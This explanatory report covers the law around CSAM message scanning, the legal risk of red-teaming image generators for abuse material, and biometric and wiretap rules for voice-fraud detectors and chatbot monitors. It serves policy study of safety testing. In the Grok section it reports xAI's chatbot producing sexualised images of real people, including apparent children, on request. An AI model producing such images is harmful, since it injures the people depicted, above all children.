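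National figures can also be disputed. A spokesperson for the Swiss federal police said just under 10% of about 9,000 reports were criminally relevant. NCMEC then examined the images and videos in its 2020 reports to Switzerland and estimated that at least 63% of the image-based reports contained graphic CSAM, even under a narrow definition. The two percentages have different denominators and are based on different tests, so both could be roughly accurate. But the gap is too large for one country's rate to be a reliable measure of how well scanning works.

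Human review does not eliminate false positives. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment with a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures after his phone backed them up. Google's process includes a check by a human reviewer, who would have seen the pictures without the medical context. The police investigated and cleared the father, but Google refused to restore his account, and he lost years of emails and photographs. These pictures were in cloud storage, but a classifier that scans messages could make the same mistake.

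Police can also pass on false alarms. In June 2026, *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) reported that the BKA had accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos. The BKA admitted the error after the journalists asked about it. No message scanner was involved, but the case shows how an automated accusation can go out in the police's name before anyone has watched the video.

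Confidentiality also protects children, since victims need private ways to speak to a trusted adult, a support organisation or a lawyer, as the regulation's preamble points out. The regulation doesn't affect national rules on professional secrecy, but a scanner must process a message before it can identify it as one from a client to a lawyer.

### The child-protection reply

Supporters of scanning point out that more than 100,000 of the German tips in one year concerned possible crimes. ECPAT Deutschland (2026), a German children's rights group, notes that such tips often start an investigation. The detectives' union BDK adds that they mostly concern material in private channels such as messengers, email and cloud storage, where the public is unlikely to come across it. Abusers who receive pictures from other abusers cannot be relied on to report them.

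The harm also continues after the abuse stops. NCMEC describes a baby boy in Germany whose legal guardian abused him, and whose images companies have since found and removed more than 1,900 times. Hash matching is good at finding such copies because a person has to identify each image only once. Without it, the same image can circulate for decades.

The IWF rejects the description of scanning as mass surveillance because software compares pictures with known material or looks for signs of abuse, and people see only what it flags. Critics answer that the software still has to process every message to find the few that matter. The two sides largely agree on how the technology works but disagree about whether a machine's inspection of a private message is a serious intrusion if no human sees the result. The EU's preamble treats it as an intrusion that lawmakers must justify.

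The IWF argues that strict legal limits and independent oversight prevent anyone from turning the tools against political opponents. The limits are real, but they are legal rather than technical. Hash-matching software flags any image whose number is on its list, whether it shows an abused child or a protest poster, so users have to trust whoever controls the list.

The main weakness in the case for scanning is that nobody has shown how much of its benefit depends on the derogation. The BDK's description of private channels includes cloud storage, which is not a messaging service, and the German totals don't separate the two. From July 2027 national governments must publish yearly figures on reports, children identified through scanning, and people convicted. If they do so properly, those figures would be much better evidence of whether scanning is proportionate than the number of tips is.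 The privacy side, similarly, has not shown that targeted searches or user reports would find the children whom general scanning finds now.

### Where the permanent law stands

The European Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022 that would have let authorities order services to scan messages. National governments could not agree on this for more than three years. The Council then dropped compulsory scanning from its position, and negotiations with Parliament began in December 2025.

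By June 2026, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), the Council wanted to let services scan all their users voluntarily, while Parliament wanted to require scanning, but only of users under suspicion. The Council's version would make the current derogation permanent and leave companies to decide whether scanning is worth the work of meeting the conditions. Under Parliament's version, a company could no longer avoid that burden by choosing not to scan, but most people's messages would stay confidential.

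Negotiators had not reached an agreement when the IWF launched a petition before a new round of talks in Brussels, and the charity expected the process to take some months longer. If no permanent law applies by 3 April 2028, a third gap will begin. The Commission must report by 31 January 2028 on how the current derogation has worked, including its error rates and proportionality. That deadline leaves lawmakers nine weeks to act on the findings.

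## Testing image generators for child abuse material

AI companies use red teaming, which means trying to make a model produce output it should refuse. Testing an image generator this way for child sexual abuse material is legally risky, because if the generator produces any, an employee has made an illegal image. That is a bigger risk than a messaging service takes when it scans private messages without permission, which breaks a confidentiality rule. A company that releases the generator without this test has usually committed no crime.

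### Why a successful test can be a crime

US federal law punishes anyone who knowingly makes or possesses CSAM, including altered pictures of identifiable children. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code extends this to obscene images of children who don't exist, and making one carries five to 20 years in prison. The section has a defence for people who promptly destroy the images or report them to the police, but it covers only possession of fewer than three images.

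The First Amendment protects some AI-generated images from these laws. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) explains that the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that purely synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or show an identifiable child. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, concluded in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that some AI-generated CSAM is therefore lawful, but that faked sexual images of real teenage girls are not.

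Testers can't plan tests to fit this exception, because they don't know what a model will generate until they run it. Whether an image is obscene depends partly on local community standards and on whether it has serious scientific or other value. A company could argue that its test images have scientific value, but it would have to persuade a jury.

In *United States v. Anderegg*, which Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* describes, prosecutors charged a man under section 1466A over images he had made with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The judge dismissed the possession charge in February 2025 because an older precedent protects the private possession of obscene material at home, but he let the production charge go ahead. The dismissal offers little help to a company's testers, who work in a lab rather than at home and produce images as well as possess them.

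A good motive is a weak defence to a charge of trading or possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a journalist who said he had traded CSAM online to research a story. The rule is harsh, but courts can't easily tell a researcher from a collector who claims to be one, and a picture of a real child's abuse harms that child no matter who holds it.

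UK law is slightly more lenient about possession. Someone who holds an indecent image of a child can plead a legitimate reason, but that defence doesn't cover making one, which carries up to ten years in prison. A narrower defence covers making an image when this is necessary to prevent or investigate crime, but it is doubtful whether that includes a company's routine safety tests. The Home Office accepted in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for CSAM.

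In the EU, whether companies can legally test image generators for CSAM depends on the country. A 2011 directive requires member states to punish making and possessing CSAM "without right". According to its preamble, these words let governments create a defence for scientific or similar purposes. German law, for example, exempts possession that serves only official or professional duties. An AI company could argue that safety testing is a professional duty, but that argument might fail.

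### Why releasing an untested model usually isn't

The company behind a general image generator rarely intends anyone to make CSAM with it, and most of the relevant offences require intent. For example, under the UK's new law on AI models made for abuse, people who adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image generator" will face up to five years in prison. The government promised in its factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (UK Government, 2026), that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse. Mai and colleagues confirm that the offence depends on the program's purpose, not on what it can do.

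Some US states have similar laws. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM, and Tennessee's law covers tools designed for that purpose. Minnesota's stricter law bars anyone who controls a website or app from letting users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people, including children, whatever the service was meant for. The maker of a general image editor could break that law without intending any abuse.

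German prosecutors could also go further than the British government says it wants to. For *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), two public prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed the same hypothetical cases and then resolved their disagreements. They agreed that the user who requests the image is the main offender. The person responsible for the model can be guilty of helping, but only if they act with intent, which under German law includes knowingly accepting the risk.

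A provider with up-to-date safeguards is unlikely to be charged with helping users create child sexual abuse material (CSAM), while missing or outdated safeguards may suggest that it accepted the risk. Banning CSAM in the terms of use offers no protection, and a prosecutor could even use the ban as evidence that the provider foresaw the misuse. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore recommend several safeguards, including red teaming. A German provider that follows this advice lowers its own risk of being charged with helping users, but may expose its testers to charges of possessing any CSAM they generate.

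### Classifiers and the images their developers can't hold

The same laws restrict the people who build classifiers to catch new CSAM, because classifiers learn from examples.

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) covers who may hold child sexual abuse material (CSAM), train classifiers on it or generate it, mainly under US law. It was written by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection software. The police may do all three. Reporting hotlines such as NCMEC may hold CSAM and train on it, but can't generate it. AI companies can get hashes of known images, but generally can't hold the images or train on them. In some cases a company may convert CSAM found on its own platform into embeddings, which are lists of numbers describing a picture's features, and train a classifier on those.

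Most developers therefore work through a partner that is legally allowed to hold the images. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) that when one of Thorn's models performs badly, his team has to wait for the partner to explain what went wrong, which slows the work.

Others train or test on lawful substitutes. Mai and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for real CSAM, and that researchers could overstate how well their tools work. A classifier that does well on substitutes could still miss real abuse or flag innocent pictures like the San Francisco father's.

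Companies often train image generators on pictures collected from the internet with minimal cleaning, and Kale and colleagues note that researchers have found CSAM in datasets used to train popular models. A developer who unknowingly collects such a picture lacks the knowledge that the possession offence requires, while a classifier developer who collects it on purpose has that knowledge. This distinction is normal in criminal law, but here it puts a developer trying to catch abuse at greater legal risk than a careless one.

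There is still a good case for limiting who can hold the images. Every additional copy could be leaked or stolen, and the children in the pictures never agreed to help train software. Embeddings and partnerships with hotlines are slower than direct access, but they limit how many people see the abuse.

### What Stanford's interviews found

The main evidence that the law discourages testing comes from a 2025 Stanford study that Pfefferkorn co-wrote. The researchers interviewed 52 people, examined documents from four public school districts and analysed state laws, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The interviewees were educators, platform staff, police officers, US legislators and victims. The interviews ran from mid-2024 to early 2025 (Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). The researchers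 concluded that legal risk was hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream companies that build AI models.

Most of the study covered other topics, especially how schools respond when pupils make fake nudes of each other, so the finding about testing rests on only some of the interviews. The study also doesn't measure how many tests companies gave up or how many faults they missed as a result. Companies that would like immunity have a reason to emphasise legal risk.

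However, others with different interests agree. The Home Office would have little reason to exaggerate a defect in its own country's law. Rust-Smith said that Thorn would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. Mithani describes no prosecution of a good-faith tester, but a company's lawyers could still object to testing because it can carry a prison sentence.

Kale and colleagues, drawing on the Stanford study, report that some developers respond by testing for substitutes, meaning lawful output that suggests what else the model could produce, while others avoid testing for child abuse material entirely. Substitutes can suggest that a model is dangerous, but they can't confirm that a safeguard blocks actual abuse material.

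Cleaning the training data doesn't remove the need to test either, because models can combine things they learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained a model on separate pictures of blond people and people in glasses. It could then draw blond people in glasses, though none of its training pictures showed this combination. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani of a similar preliminary result. Her team removed about 94% of the pictures of children from a model's training data, and the model could still draw a child wearing glasses.

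The law hasn't stopped all testing. Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site Civitai committed in 2024 to Thorn's child-safety principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM, and Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts test for child sexual exploitation material. Few companies publicly explain how they test. The Tech Coalition, an industry body, advises in *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* that tests should reflect how offenders behave while staying within the law, but those two aims conflict for CSAM.

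### Grok and the question of will

Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January, British and EU regulators opened investigations and xAI restricted the feature.

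Pfefferkorn responded with an opinion article asking Congress for immediate hearings and a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. According to Newser's summary, she also wrote that companies like xAI "could be doing more to make their models safer". The technology blog Pixel Envy, in *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, agreed with her that the law limits testing but doubted that xAI was much interested in a safer model.

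The facts of the scandal support that doubt. Users got the images by asking for them openly, and Grok also sexualized photographs of adults. xAI could have found this fault lawfully by testing with pictures of consenting adults, so the ban on making CSAM doesn't explain why it released the feature. xAI was also able to restrict the feature within weeks of governments objecting.

A safe harbour would therefore probably not have prevented the Grok scandal. It would help companies that already want to test, which matters because tens of millions of people use their models. It would also make it harder for a reluctant company to use the law as an excuse for not testing. But only a duty to test, or a serious penalty for a model that fails, would change the behaviour of a company that doesn't care.

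### The UK's Technology Testing Defence

The UK has gone furthest towards protecting testers. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets a minister create defences for people the government has authorised to test technology. These testers could investigate whether somebody has made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, or test whether an ordinary tool can create it. The provision in the bill's first version covered only investigations of child abuse image generators. In November 2025, the Home Office replaced that provision with the broader power, which also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults.

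The Act doesn't limit who may be authorised. When ministers announced the plan, they mentioned AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF, and the UK Government noted that it could also authorise its own civil servants. The regulations may

- attach conditions to each authorisation,
- let the minister change, suspend or withdraw it,
- make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions, and
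- charge testers fees to cover the government's costs.

Parliament must approve the regulations, but not each authorisation. The Home Office says it left so much out of the Act because AI changes quickly and the conditions are likely to be technical.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only allows the minister to make regulations. Mai and colleagues, several of whom work at the government's AI Security Institute, wrote in November that the defence was not yet operational. A British company that tests for CSAM today therefore faces the same legal risk as before the Act.

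The Act lists the offences that the defence can cover, including making and possessing CSAM, possessing a child abuse image generator, and creating or sharing intimate images of adults without their consent. The list omits the new offence on tools for making intimate images of adults, which Mai and colleagues identify as section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act. An authorised tester could therefore lawfully create such an image but might still commit an offence involving the tool. The minister can add the missing offence by regulation.

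Even a working defence would regulate companies that test more heavily than those that don't. A company that wants to test will need an authorisation, may have to pay for it, and can commit a crime by breaking its conditions. Section 111 doesn't require anyone to test, so a company can avoid these obligations by choosing not to find out what its model can generate.

A British authorisation also has no force abroad. If a tester in London stores the results on a server in Virginia, US law may still apply. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that Germany can prosecute CSAM offences committed anywhere in the world, even when no German is involved. A German prosecutor is unlikely to charge a tester whom the British government has approved, but an international company would want firmer legal assurance.

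### Remedies in the US

Mai and colleagues found no testing exemption in US federal law. Mithani reports that Arkansas has one in its law on possessing CSAM. An Arkansas company that relied on the exemption could still face federal charges for the same images, because a state can't excuse anyone from a federal crime.

Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow federal statute. The Department of Justice could act sooner by promising in a public letter not to prosecute good-faith testers, much as it did for computer security researchers in 2022. The president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either the letter or the order, as President Trump did with President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. The department could instead make private agreements with individual companies, which might suit the largest laboratories but would be impractical for everyone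 else.

A promise from federal prosecutors not to charge testers wouldn't bind state prosecutors, and most states have their own laws against AI-generated CSAM. A federal statute could override those laws, but only if Congress wrote it to do so.

Two Senate bills deal with related problems. One is the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025 to encourage developers to find and remove known CSAM in their training data (Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025)). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish a voluntary framework, and developers who followed it would get conditional immunity from civil lawsuits, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025). This immunity would help developers who fear what a search might turn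 up, but it wouldn't prevent criminal charges, and the bill covers training data rather than tests of finished models.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the other bill on 21 July 2026 with one Republican co-sponsor (AIP, *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026*, 2026). It would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI that generates CSAM or non-consensual intimate images, and would require NIST to develop benchmarks and testing quickly (PolicyRisk, *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Kale and colleagues note that no standard CSAM dataset exists for evaluating models, because it would be illegal to access, so NIST would face the same obstacle as the companies unless Congress removed it.

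Congress is open to some exceptions. The Senate has passed *S. 3023*, which would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for the police. It is harder to win political support for an exception for testing. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that she had heard people in Washington argue that safer red teaming would only help Big Tech, which they thought should be punished.

### Does the EU's ban protect testers?

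The AI Act's new ban on systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate images gives companies a stronger reason to test, because a provider that relies on having adequate safeguards can hardly show they work without trying to get past them.

The ban doesn't protect the people who run those tests. Article 2(8) exempts testing from the AI Act until a system goes on the market, so a company wouldn't break the ban by testing a model before release. But the article also requires testers to obey other EU law, and it doesn't change the national criminal laws that could send them to prison.

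A tester's position may be worse after release, because the exemption no longer applies and the ban also covers users who seek such output. Read literally, the ban could cover an outside auditor who deliberately tries to get CSAM from a product on sale. A regulator would probably not fine that auditor, but the auditor has no written guarantee of this.

National governments could fix the criminal-law problem themselves, because the 2011 directive lets them provide a defence for scientific purposes. A company with testers in five EU countries might then have to meet the terms of five different defences.

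### Could a safe harbour shelter offenders?

The danger is that offenders will claim to be testers. Pfefferkorn would reduce it by protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would exclude a lone collector who calls himself a researcher, but an offender could still register a company or get a job at one. It would also exclude independent researchers, who might be more willing than employees to publish bad results.

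The UK's approach is safer on this point because testers must get permission in advance. If the police find child sexual abuse material on somebody's computer, they can check whether that person has an authorisation, and no jury has to guess at the person's motives. The drawback is that the government decides who may check AI models, and it may decide slowly.

Authorised testers can still misbehave, as the Home Office acknowledged when it asked for the power to fine testers who fail to follow safety conditions. A fine would be a light punishment for somebody who took test images home. It therefore matters whether the regulations also remove the defence from testers who break the conditions. If they do, the ordinary offences would apply, which carry much heavier sentences.

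Honest testing can do harm too. If a model has learned a real child's face, a test could produce a new sexual image of that child, which Mai and colleagues regard as a further violation of the victim. The work can also traumatise the people who do it. These are reasons to allow few tests, under close supervision. Kale and colleagues ask policymakers to permit secure evaluations, but only by vetted institutions. In the US that would require a change in the law, since hotlines may not generate CSAM, and the police are allowed to but often lack the money or expertise.

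Offenders gain little from a safe harbour that requires advance permission. They can already adapt freely available models on their own computers, and the UK government reports that some sell the results to other offenders. Because the defence depends on prior authorisation, they also can't use it as an excuse after arrest, which a badly drafted law could allow.

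## Voice-fraud and deepfake detectors under biometric and wiretap law

A company that checks callers' identities by voice has to hold measurements of their voices. This is legally risky, though less so than holding the images needed to build a classifier for abuse images. In Illinois, people can sue for $1,000 or more if a company measures their voice or face without written consent. In California, software that analyses a customer's call for a business may be an illegal wiretap. Both laws also apply to generative systems, but they are a particular problem for fraud detectors, which need to recognise criminals who won't consent.

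### What the Illinois act requires

Software makes a voiceprint by measuring features of somebody's speech, such as pitch and cadence, and turning them into numbers that can identify the speaker. A recording alone is not a voiceprint. Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers voiceprints, fingerprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand geometry or face geometry. It excludes photographs, but courts have applied it to face scans that software makes from photographs. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case.

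Before a company collects any of this data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. An electronic signature is enough. The company must also publish a schedule for deleting the data no later than three years after its last contact with the person. It may not sell the data, and it usually needs consent to share it.

Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or their actual losses if those are higher. Illinois's highest court ruled in 2019 that plaintiffs don't have to show any harm beyond the violation.

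In 2023 the same court held, in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle's workers scanned their fingerprints to see their pay records, and the company estimated that the ruling could cost it more than $17 billion for about 9,500 workers. Illinois changed the law in August 2024, so that a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method commits one violation. Under the new rule, 9,500 workers could recover $9.5 million at $1,000 each. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new limit to cases already pending when the law changed, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

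The Illinois act has no general exception for preventing fraud. A bank's customer can sign a release when setting up voice login, but a tool that compares callers with the voices of known fraudsters would also need signed releases from those fraudsters. Washington State's 2017 biometric law exempts data that a company collects to prevent fraud or theft. Illinois does exempt government agencies, contractors working for them, and financial institutions that a federal privacy law already covers. The exemption for financial institutions decided the best-known case against a voice monitor.

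### The case against Amazon and Pindrop

Several Illinois residents called John Hancock, a financial services company, about their retirement accounts. Amazon Web Services routed the calls, and Pindrop, a security company, used voiceprints to check the callers' identities. The callers said nobody had asked for their consent.

The plaintiffs first sued Amazon in Illinois in 2019, but a federal judge there dismissed the case because their own phone calls were the only activity in the state. They sued again in Delaware and added Pindrop as a defendant. The Delaware court dismissed the claims against Pindrop in 2023 and ruled for Amazon in 2024. On 12 May 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld both Delaware rulings in *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services*.

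The Illinois act exempts financial institutions, and Pindrop counted as one even though it isn't a bank. The act uses a federal definition that includes businesses whose activities the Federal Reserve considers closely related to banking. The Federal Reserve's list of these activities includes "authenticating the identity of persons conducting financial and nonfinancial transactions", which Pindrop did for John Hancock's customers.

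Amazon could not use the same exemption, which doesn't cover companies that merely provide services to a financial institution, as Biometric Update's *Pindrop exempted from biometric data privacy lawsuit* explains. Amazon won because the act applies only to conduct that takes place mainly in Illinois, and it received the calls in Virginia, sent some to Pindrop in Georgia and connected them to John Hancock in Massachusetts.

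So neither company had to prove that the callers had consented. But the judge in Delaware refused to block a similar suit against Amazon in an Illinois state court, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon can't block BIPA voice biometrics case even though federal case failed*.

The ruling helps companies that verify callers for banks and insurers. Its effect is less clear when the same company screens calls for a hospital. The Federal Reserve's wording includes "nonfinancial" transactions, but the Third Circuit case involved people calling about their retirement accounts.

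A deepfake detector that only checks whether a voice is synthetic has a weaker claim to the exemption, since it doesn't verify anyone's identity. But its maker can argue that it needs no exemption because it makes no voiceprint. The detector looks for traces that speech generators leave in the sound, which doesn't require identifying the speaker.

That argument may fail if the company could identify the speaker. In *Delgado v. Meta*, a Facebook user in Illinois complained that Meta had collected her voiceprint through audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her. The judge refused to end the case before trial because there was evidence that Meta could link recordings to accounts. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* quotes the judge as saying that the act "applies if it could". A company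 that stores detailed voice measurements next to callers' phone numbers might face the same argument, even if it only looks for deepfakes.

### Claims against companies that clone voices

In May 2026 a group of journalists and audiobook narrators sued Google, alleging that it had extracted voiceprints from their recordings to train products such as Gemini Live. They filed related suits against Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and others, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Loevy & Loevy, alleges that ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, took recordings from other websites without notice and built the speakers' biometric signatures into its models. The firm's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) argues that Google knew how to ask permission because it had built a consent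 system for customers who want to clone a voice.

The plaintiffs' theory is technically plausible. In 2018 Google researchers published a voice-cloning system built around a neural network trained to tell speakers apart, the same task voice authentication performs. But a model can learn to speak from thousands of recordings without making a separate voiceprint for each person.

Google argues that the plaintiffs haven't identified which recordings it used or given facts to show that it extracted their voiceprints, according to Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*. Google and Meta both asked judges to dismiss the suits in late July (MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026)), and the judges appear not to have ruled on either motion by early December.

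Courts have so far applied the same rules to monitors and to other AI companies. The geographical limit that protected Amazon in the Pindrop case had already protected it and Microsoft in 2022, when they defeated claims over a training dataset of faces because they had used it only in New York and Washington (IAPP's *Judge grants 'summary judgment' for Amazon, Microsoft in BIPA cases* (2022)). Voice assistants have no special protection either. A federal judge has let about 1.2 million Alexa users sue Amazon together over its Voice ID feature (Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025)). At $1,000 each, they could claim $1.2 billion.

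Companies that sell voice authentication and companies that train voice generators each have some practical advantages. A plaintiff can easily show that an authentication company makes voiceprints, because the company advertises that it recognises voices, whereas a company that trains a voice generator can demand proof. But the authentication company can ask each customer for consent, while a company that has trained a model on recordings from the internet would have to find and ask everyone in them. It also can't use the financial exemption just because some of its customers are banks.

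Companies that clone voices may also face claims that don't depend on voiceprints. In October 2026, a California judge let David Greene, a former NPR host, continue his suit against Google over an AI voice in NotebookLM (Coats 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*).

### When call analysis becomes a wiretap

California's Invasion of Privacy Act generally bars outsiders from listening to a call unless everyone on it consents. Victims can claim $5,000 per violation. A business doesn't violate the main provision by listening to its own calls, because it is a party to them. But if it uses another company's software to transcribe calls, look for fraud or measure how angry customers are, that company may count as an outsider.

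Courts disagree about when that company becomes an outsider. Some treat its software as the business's own tool, like a tape recorder, unless the company actually uses the calls for its own purposes. Others ask only whether the company could use them that way. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that the federal court in *Ambriz v. Google* chose the second test, following the earlier *Javier v. Assurance IQ*.

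*Ambriz* concerns Google call-centre software whose virtual agent answers customers' calls. If the agent transfers a caller to a human, the software allegedly keeps listening and advises the employee (Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024)). The first complaint, about calls to Verizon, failed in June 2024 because the law exempts phone companies and their agents. More plaintiffs then joined the case. Businesses using the product include Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, according to MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*.

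On 10 February 2025 the judge let the amended case go ahead. Google's terms of service allowed it to use call data for its own purposes under certain conditions, and the judge reasoned that "it would be illogical" for Google to reserve a right to do something it could not do (Top Class Actions, 2025). It didn't yet matter whether Google had ever used the data. The case was still at an early stage in August 2026, when the plaintiffs opposed another motion to dismiss. They argued that Google can't rely on the privacy policies of businesses that use its product to show that callers consented (MLex, *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say*, 2026).

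This test is a problem for fraud detectors because they improve by learning from many clients' calls. A detector that has learned from a call that tricked one bank may protect another bank the next day. But a vendor that pools calls this way could be using them for its own benefit. In August 2025 another federal judge let a case continue against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant takes pizza orders. According to Duane Morris' *Northern District California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, courts are increasingly willing to treat vendors as outsiders when they use calls to improve their own technology.

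ConverseNow's assistant and Google's virtual agent both talk to customers, so the law doesn't apply only to monitors. A vendor that just analyses calls may still have a harder time, because customers know they are talking to an ordering assistant but may not know that a second system is analysing the call. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a ruling that undisclosed software could amount to eavesdropping if it looks for certain phrases or measures callers' sentiment.

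Federal wiretap law is easier to satisfy because it usually requires only one party's consent, which the business can give. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim, brought only under federal law, over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics.

Aiello criticizes the capability test in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, contrasting *Ambriz* with *Popa v. Microsoft*, in which an appeals court later found that routine website tracking had caused the plaintiff no actual harm. Federal courts can't hear a case without such harm, so *Popa* may help companies whose software could have misused a call but did not. Plaintiffs may still be able to sue in state court, where that requirement doesn't apply.

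A business can avoid much of this risk by announcing at the start of each call that a named company's software will analyse it. Honest customers lose little from hearing this, and if a fraudster hangs up, the business no longer has to deal with the call. The announcement would not satisfy the Illinois act, however, which requires a signature.

### Safety monitoring of chatbots

A safety classifier that reads chatbot conversations does much the same thing as Google's call-centre software. If OpenAI runs the classifier on its own chatbot, it can argue that it is a party to the conversation, as it could under the EU's confidentiality rules. It can also ask users to accept monitoring in its terms of service.

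An independent monitoring company is in a worse position, because a court that followed *Ambriz* might treat it as an outsider if it could use the conversations to improve its own classifier. The same could happen to an AI company whose model runs a retailer's customer service chatbot. If it keeps the chats for a month to look for abuse, it could also use them for training, even if it has promised the retailer not to.

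Companies could build monitors that can't reuse the data they read, perhaps by running them on the client's own servers. This would protect users better than a promise not to reuse the data, but it would also stop the monitor's developer from studying the cases it missed. Companies could instead rely on the AI company's own safety team, which is legally simpler but leaves the AI company checking itself.

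Plaintiffs still have to say what a company did with their messages. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit that accused Google of using its Gemini assistant to track users' emails, chats and video calls. According to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*, the plaintiffs had not given enough detail about what data Google accessed, but the judge let them try again.

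### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

EU law also regulates tools that analyze voice more strictly than tools that analyze text. This difference is separate from the confidentiality rules that govern message scanning. The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. It bans this in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifies such tools as high-risk elsewhere.

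The European Commission applied this definition to many kinds of monitor in its draft guidelines of May 2026. The table includes some related tools that check identity or evidence.

| Tool | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Voice login when a customer calls a bank | Not high-risk |
| Matching recordings to a database of known voices without the speakers' active involvement | High-risk |
| Inferring a caller's anger from pitch, tone and volume | High-risk |
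| Inferring emotion from typing rhythm | High-risk |
| Inferring emotion from the words somebody types | Not emotion recognition |
| Detecting that a driver is falling asleep | Not emotion recognition |
| Text chatbot that triages contacts with emergency mental health services | High-risk, as emergency triage |
| Police software that checks whether evidence is a deepfake | High-risk |

Suppose a helpline wants software that alerts staff when a caller sounds desperate. The software will probably be high-risk if it judges desperation from the caller's voice. Software that reads only a transcript isn't emotion recognition, although it could still be high-risk if it helps decide who gets emergency help. A developer can therefore avoid one set of duties by ignoring tone of voice, even though it may be the best clue to distress when a caller says they are fine.

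The European Commission has good reasons to be wary of emotion recognition. It notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that the scientific basis for these tools is doubtful. Software that reads emotions from text falls outside the definition of emotion recognition because text isn't biometric data, but the Commission's reasons don't show that such software is any more accurate.

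The safety exception is limited because the draft treats emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons at work as lawful but still high-risk. Yet the draft also places software that monitors police officers' stress for health and safety reasons outside the high-risk category, citing a passage in the Act's preamble that excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Stress is partly an emotion, so a company that sells a similar product to hospitals would have trouble knowing which example to follow.

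The preamble also excludes obvious expressions, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. A monitor could therefore report that a caller is whispering, but it could be classed as high-risk if it reported that the caller is frightened.

A generator that imitates a frightened voice isn't an emotion recognition system, because it doesn't infer anyone's feelings, but its provider must mark the output as AI-generated. A voice chatbot that adapts to the user's mood does infer feelings, and the European Commission says AI companions that do this from voice or video calls could be high-risk.

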